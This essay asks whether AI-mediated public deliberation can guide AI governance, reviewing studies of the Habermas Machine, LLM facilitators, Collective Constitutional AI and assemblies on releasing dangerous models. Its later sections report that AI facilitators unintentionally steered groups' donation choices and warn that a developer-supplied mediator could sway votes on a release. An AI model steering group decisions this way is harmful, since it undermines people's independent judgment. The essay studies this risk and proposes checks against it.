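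## Can AI-assisted public deliberation guide AI governance?

In the early 2000s, many Americans thought the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair. The rules considered how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life a transplant would give them, which seemed to count against the elderly. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the problem in public consultations and eventually produced new rules that weigh ten factors and won wide praise. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* recounts this case and identifies the 20 years the process took as a serious drawback.

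Public deliberation can improve rules without making anyone kinder. Participants can tell each other things they wouldn't have thought to ask about. An engineer who is deciding whether to release an AI model might learn from a hospital manager how long a ward can function after a cyberattack. She may also find it harder to ignore possible victims once she has met some of them. And if she has to justify her view to strangers, she can't just say that the launch would raise the value of her shares. She has to look for a reason they could accept, and she may discover that she doesn't have one.

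Groups can also make people more extreme or let the loudest person dominate, so the format of the discussion matters. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people reads balanced information, discusses it in small groups and answers the same questions before and after. *DeliberationBench* (2026) confirmed that such polls brought the average views of Democrats and Republicans closer together, but found no sign that private conversations with AI did the same. This comparison was not planned in advance, but it gives some reason to think that talking with other people matters.

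Good deliberation is expensive, however, and hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. AI might make it cheaper.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a system of language models that looks for common ground in a group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

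1. Each person privately writes a short opinion and usually gives reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predictions as if it were counting votes, and keeps the drafts that do best.
4. The participants rank those drafts themselves, which decides the group's initial statement.
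5. Each person privately criticises this statement. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants rank them too.
6. The participants choose between the initial statement and the best revised one.

Suppose five people are discussing a model that could help attackers find security holes, and the system has drafted three statements. It predicts these rankings:

| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
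|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Forbid release | Release after outside tests | Release freely |
| Two people | Release freely | Release after outside tests | Forbid release |
| One person | Release after outside tests | Forbid release | Release freely |

Outside tests get the fewest first-choice votes, but they would beat either alternative by three votes to two. The Schulze method, one way of combining the rankings, would select them because it always selects an option that beats every other head to head, if there is one. The outcome also depends on which options the language model drafts. If it had never suggested outside tests, a ban would have beaten free release by three votes to two.

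### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as the human mediator, and received some training and a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest win over amateurs. The study did not include professional mediators. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

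The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can widen the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Agreement did not increase when people only read each other's opinions, but it did seem to increase in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

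Participants in the minority made up 29% of each group on average, and their opinions had a weight of about 29% in the machine's initial statements and 36% in its revised ones. But participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If everyone in a group begins with the same false belief, the machine's output may just be a clearer version of that belief.

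*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in live five-minute discussions. The 879 participants, in groups of three, decided how to divide donations between charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely without them. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but it did not make their contributions more equal. One model, GPT-5 mini, also wrote far more than the participants, averaging 579 words per discussion to their combined 100.

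The facilitators also influenced where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower in groups with one type of facilitator than in groups without AI. Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. They had not planned this analysis, so the figure needs confirmation, but the result suggests that even a summary can unintentionally influence a group's decisions.

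### Disagreement and reasons

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the purpose of deliberation, whereas Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" and wanted people to be open to agreement while they argued. He also points out that participants never speak to one another, so they can't ask a question, answer an objection or change what the others care about. The machine therefore mostly combines preferences they already had. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions the nature of the agreement it produces.

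Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement the group accepts as legitimate, instead of expressing a single view. Participants also reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds, so their preferences weren't entirely fixed. Writing in private also keeps shy people from being shouted down. But the critics are right that it removes much of the pressure to give reasons to other people, and that pressure is one of the best arguments for deliberation.

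*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* tested AI in a conversation where people had to answer each other. The researchers asked 217 students how a self-driving car should choose between its passenger and a group of pedestrians. Some students talked in groups of three, and others in pairs joined by an AI system that posed as a student. Each student's reasoning score was the share of their claims that they supported with a reason or qualified in some way, so "the car should swerve" would count only if the student added something like "because more people would live."

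The scores averaged 0.86 with a supportive AI, 0.77 with a contrarian one and 0.76 without AI. With the supportive AI, about ten more claims in every hundred came with a reason, but bad reasons counted as much as good ones. About a fifth of the students changed their decision after the discussion, and neither AI significantly affected how many did. The supportive AI's benefit might change if people knew they were talking to AI, as they should in any public assembly.

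Agreement may be an unrealistic aim in some disputes. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen et al., 2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype for issues such as abortion, where people's views are part of their identity and coherent principles support opposing sides. One person uses it at a time. She chooses a specific question, and an AI system helps her state her belief, her reasons and how strongly she holds the belief. A separate system then writes a profile of someone who disagrees, and she argues with this imaginary opponent. The profile stays fixed during the argument so that the opponent doesn't gradually adopt her view. At the end, she gets an analysis of where the two sides differ.

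CONSIDER could help people prepare for an assembly on AI. Amodei and Häggström disagree about whether Anthropic should stop, and someone who worked through both positions might see which of their disagreements are about facts, such as how rivals would respond, and which are about the right to impose a risk. But so far only sixteen experts have tried the prototype, at a seminar in February 2026, and nobody has tested it in a controlled experiment. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that users may treat the exercise as a debate to win, or become more entrenched in their views.

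### Public rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution here is a list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that 1,002 adults voted on one another's proposals and added their own, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

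Participants' votes split them into two opinion groups. To score a statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, narrowly missing the cut-off of 0.723. One with 95% and 50% would score 0.48, even though most participants supported it. This test is considerably stricter than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

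Such a strict test leaves out the hardest questions. Participants proposed both that AI should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support in both groups to pass. When a user's request raises that conflict, the public constitution gives little guidance, and the developer's other choices will affect what the model does.

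According to Anthropic's post on the same project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the public constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small test models, one on each constitution. The one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias and did equally well in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully it followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow a particular principle.

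Anthropic kept its own constitution, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research. The public therefore influenced a released product, but the company chose which suggestion to adopt.

The project was part of a series of experiments that the Collective Intelligence Project calls alignment assemblies. Taiwan's digital ministry organised another in March 2024. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who volunteered met online in small groups to discuss fraud and false information, including scam advertisements made with AI. They strongly supported making online platforms verify their advertisers' identities. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that included such a requirement. The government already wanted to act against scams, so it is hard to tell how much the assembly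 contributed to the law.

### Should a dangerous model be released?

People can agree on rules for a chatbot's manners more easily than on whether to release a dangerous model. Suppose a new model crosses a legal danger threshold because it can break into well-defended computer systems. Its developer says the safeguards will stop most misuse. The government gathers 200 randomly chosen residents and asks whether it should permit the release.

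Participants might agree and still be wrong. Suppose 101 people vote independently on whether an AI system's safeguards will hold. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a misleading briefing lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A mediator could write an equally persuasive group statement in both cases.

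Defenders of deliberation can answer that an assembly should hear from experts who disagree with one another, as citizens' assemblies often do. A sensible process would also have independent evaluators estimate the danger and ask the residents how much danger is acceptable, and for what benefits, since engineers have no special authority on that question. An assembly could also supply some of the informed consent that Häggström wants developers to obtain. But if the evaluators disagree about the danger, the residents would have to decide how cautious to be without a reliable estimate.

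Whoever writes the question can also influence the answer. "Should patients have to wait for this model?" is likely to prompt a different discussion from "Should the company be allowed to risk an attack on hospitals?" Palomo Hernández objects that an AI system generated the questions in the Habermas Machine experiments from examples its designers had written, and that the designers then removed questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. He accepts that participants could set the questions themselves. They could also call their own witnesses.

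AI companies should not supply the mediator for a decision about their own models or a rival's. If a mediator shifted votes by as much as one facilitator shifted donations in Parisi and colleagues' experiment, support for a release could fall from 53% to 47.5%. Organisers could look for such effects by giving some groups a human mediator and others AI mediators from different developers. If the groups' conclusions were very different, the government would have good reason not to rely on any of them.

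An assembly also leaves out most of the people its decision would affect. The Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight, but it can't weigh the views of a group with no members present. Anthropic's project excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because their suggestions in early trials were often off topic, yet a cyberattack could harm them as much as anyone. Larger assemblies would help. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests that 1,000 people could meet at 100 virtual tables. AI would look for common ground at each table, then combine the results in stages. Assemblies could also include people from other countries.

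An assembly can't include people who have not been born. Some members could argue on their behalf, or an AI system could write criticisms from their point of view, but both approaches would rely on guesses about what future people will want. A more modest protection would be to require much broader support for choices that later generations can't reverse, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download.

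Speed is also a problem. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI makes mediators faster, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but it seems a poor way to decide about AI, since the representatives could share the faults of the model under discussion. The assembly could instead decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a developer must provide. Evaluators could then apply its standard to each new model within days. The standard might not cover a new kind of danger, so officials would still need the power to stop a release in an emergency.

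Finally, a developer could hear the residents' objections and release the model anyway. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* says that the Habermas Machine is not meant to produce binding policies on its own. This is a weakness if the assembly is supposed to restrain a company, but it would be strange for 200 unelected people to bind everyone else just because they had deliberated carefully. Ireland found a good way to combine deliberation with a popular vote. Its Citizens' Assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

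A parliament could adopt the assembly's AI standard as law, or require the regulator to follow it or publicly explain why not. The standard would then apply to every developer in the country, so a company that followed it would not lose customers to a domestic rival that didn't. People would also have to trust the process. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups may be much less willing to accept deliberation if AI mediates it, which is another reason to offer human mediators.

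Foreign developers could ignore the standard unless their own governments adopted something similar. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* speculates that AI could help countries negotiate the text of international rules, but the countries would first have to agree to use it, and the United States and China might struggle to agree on whose AI to trust.
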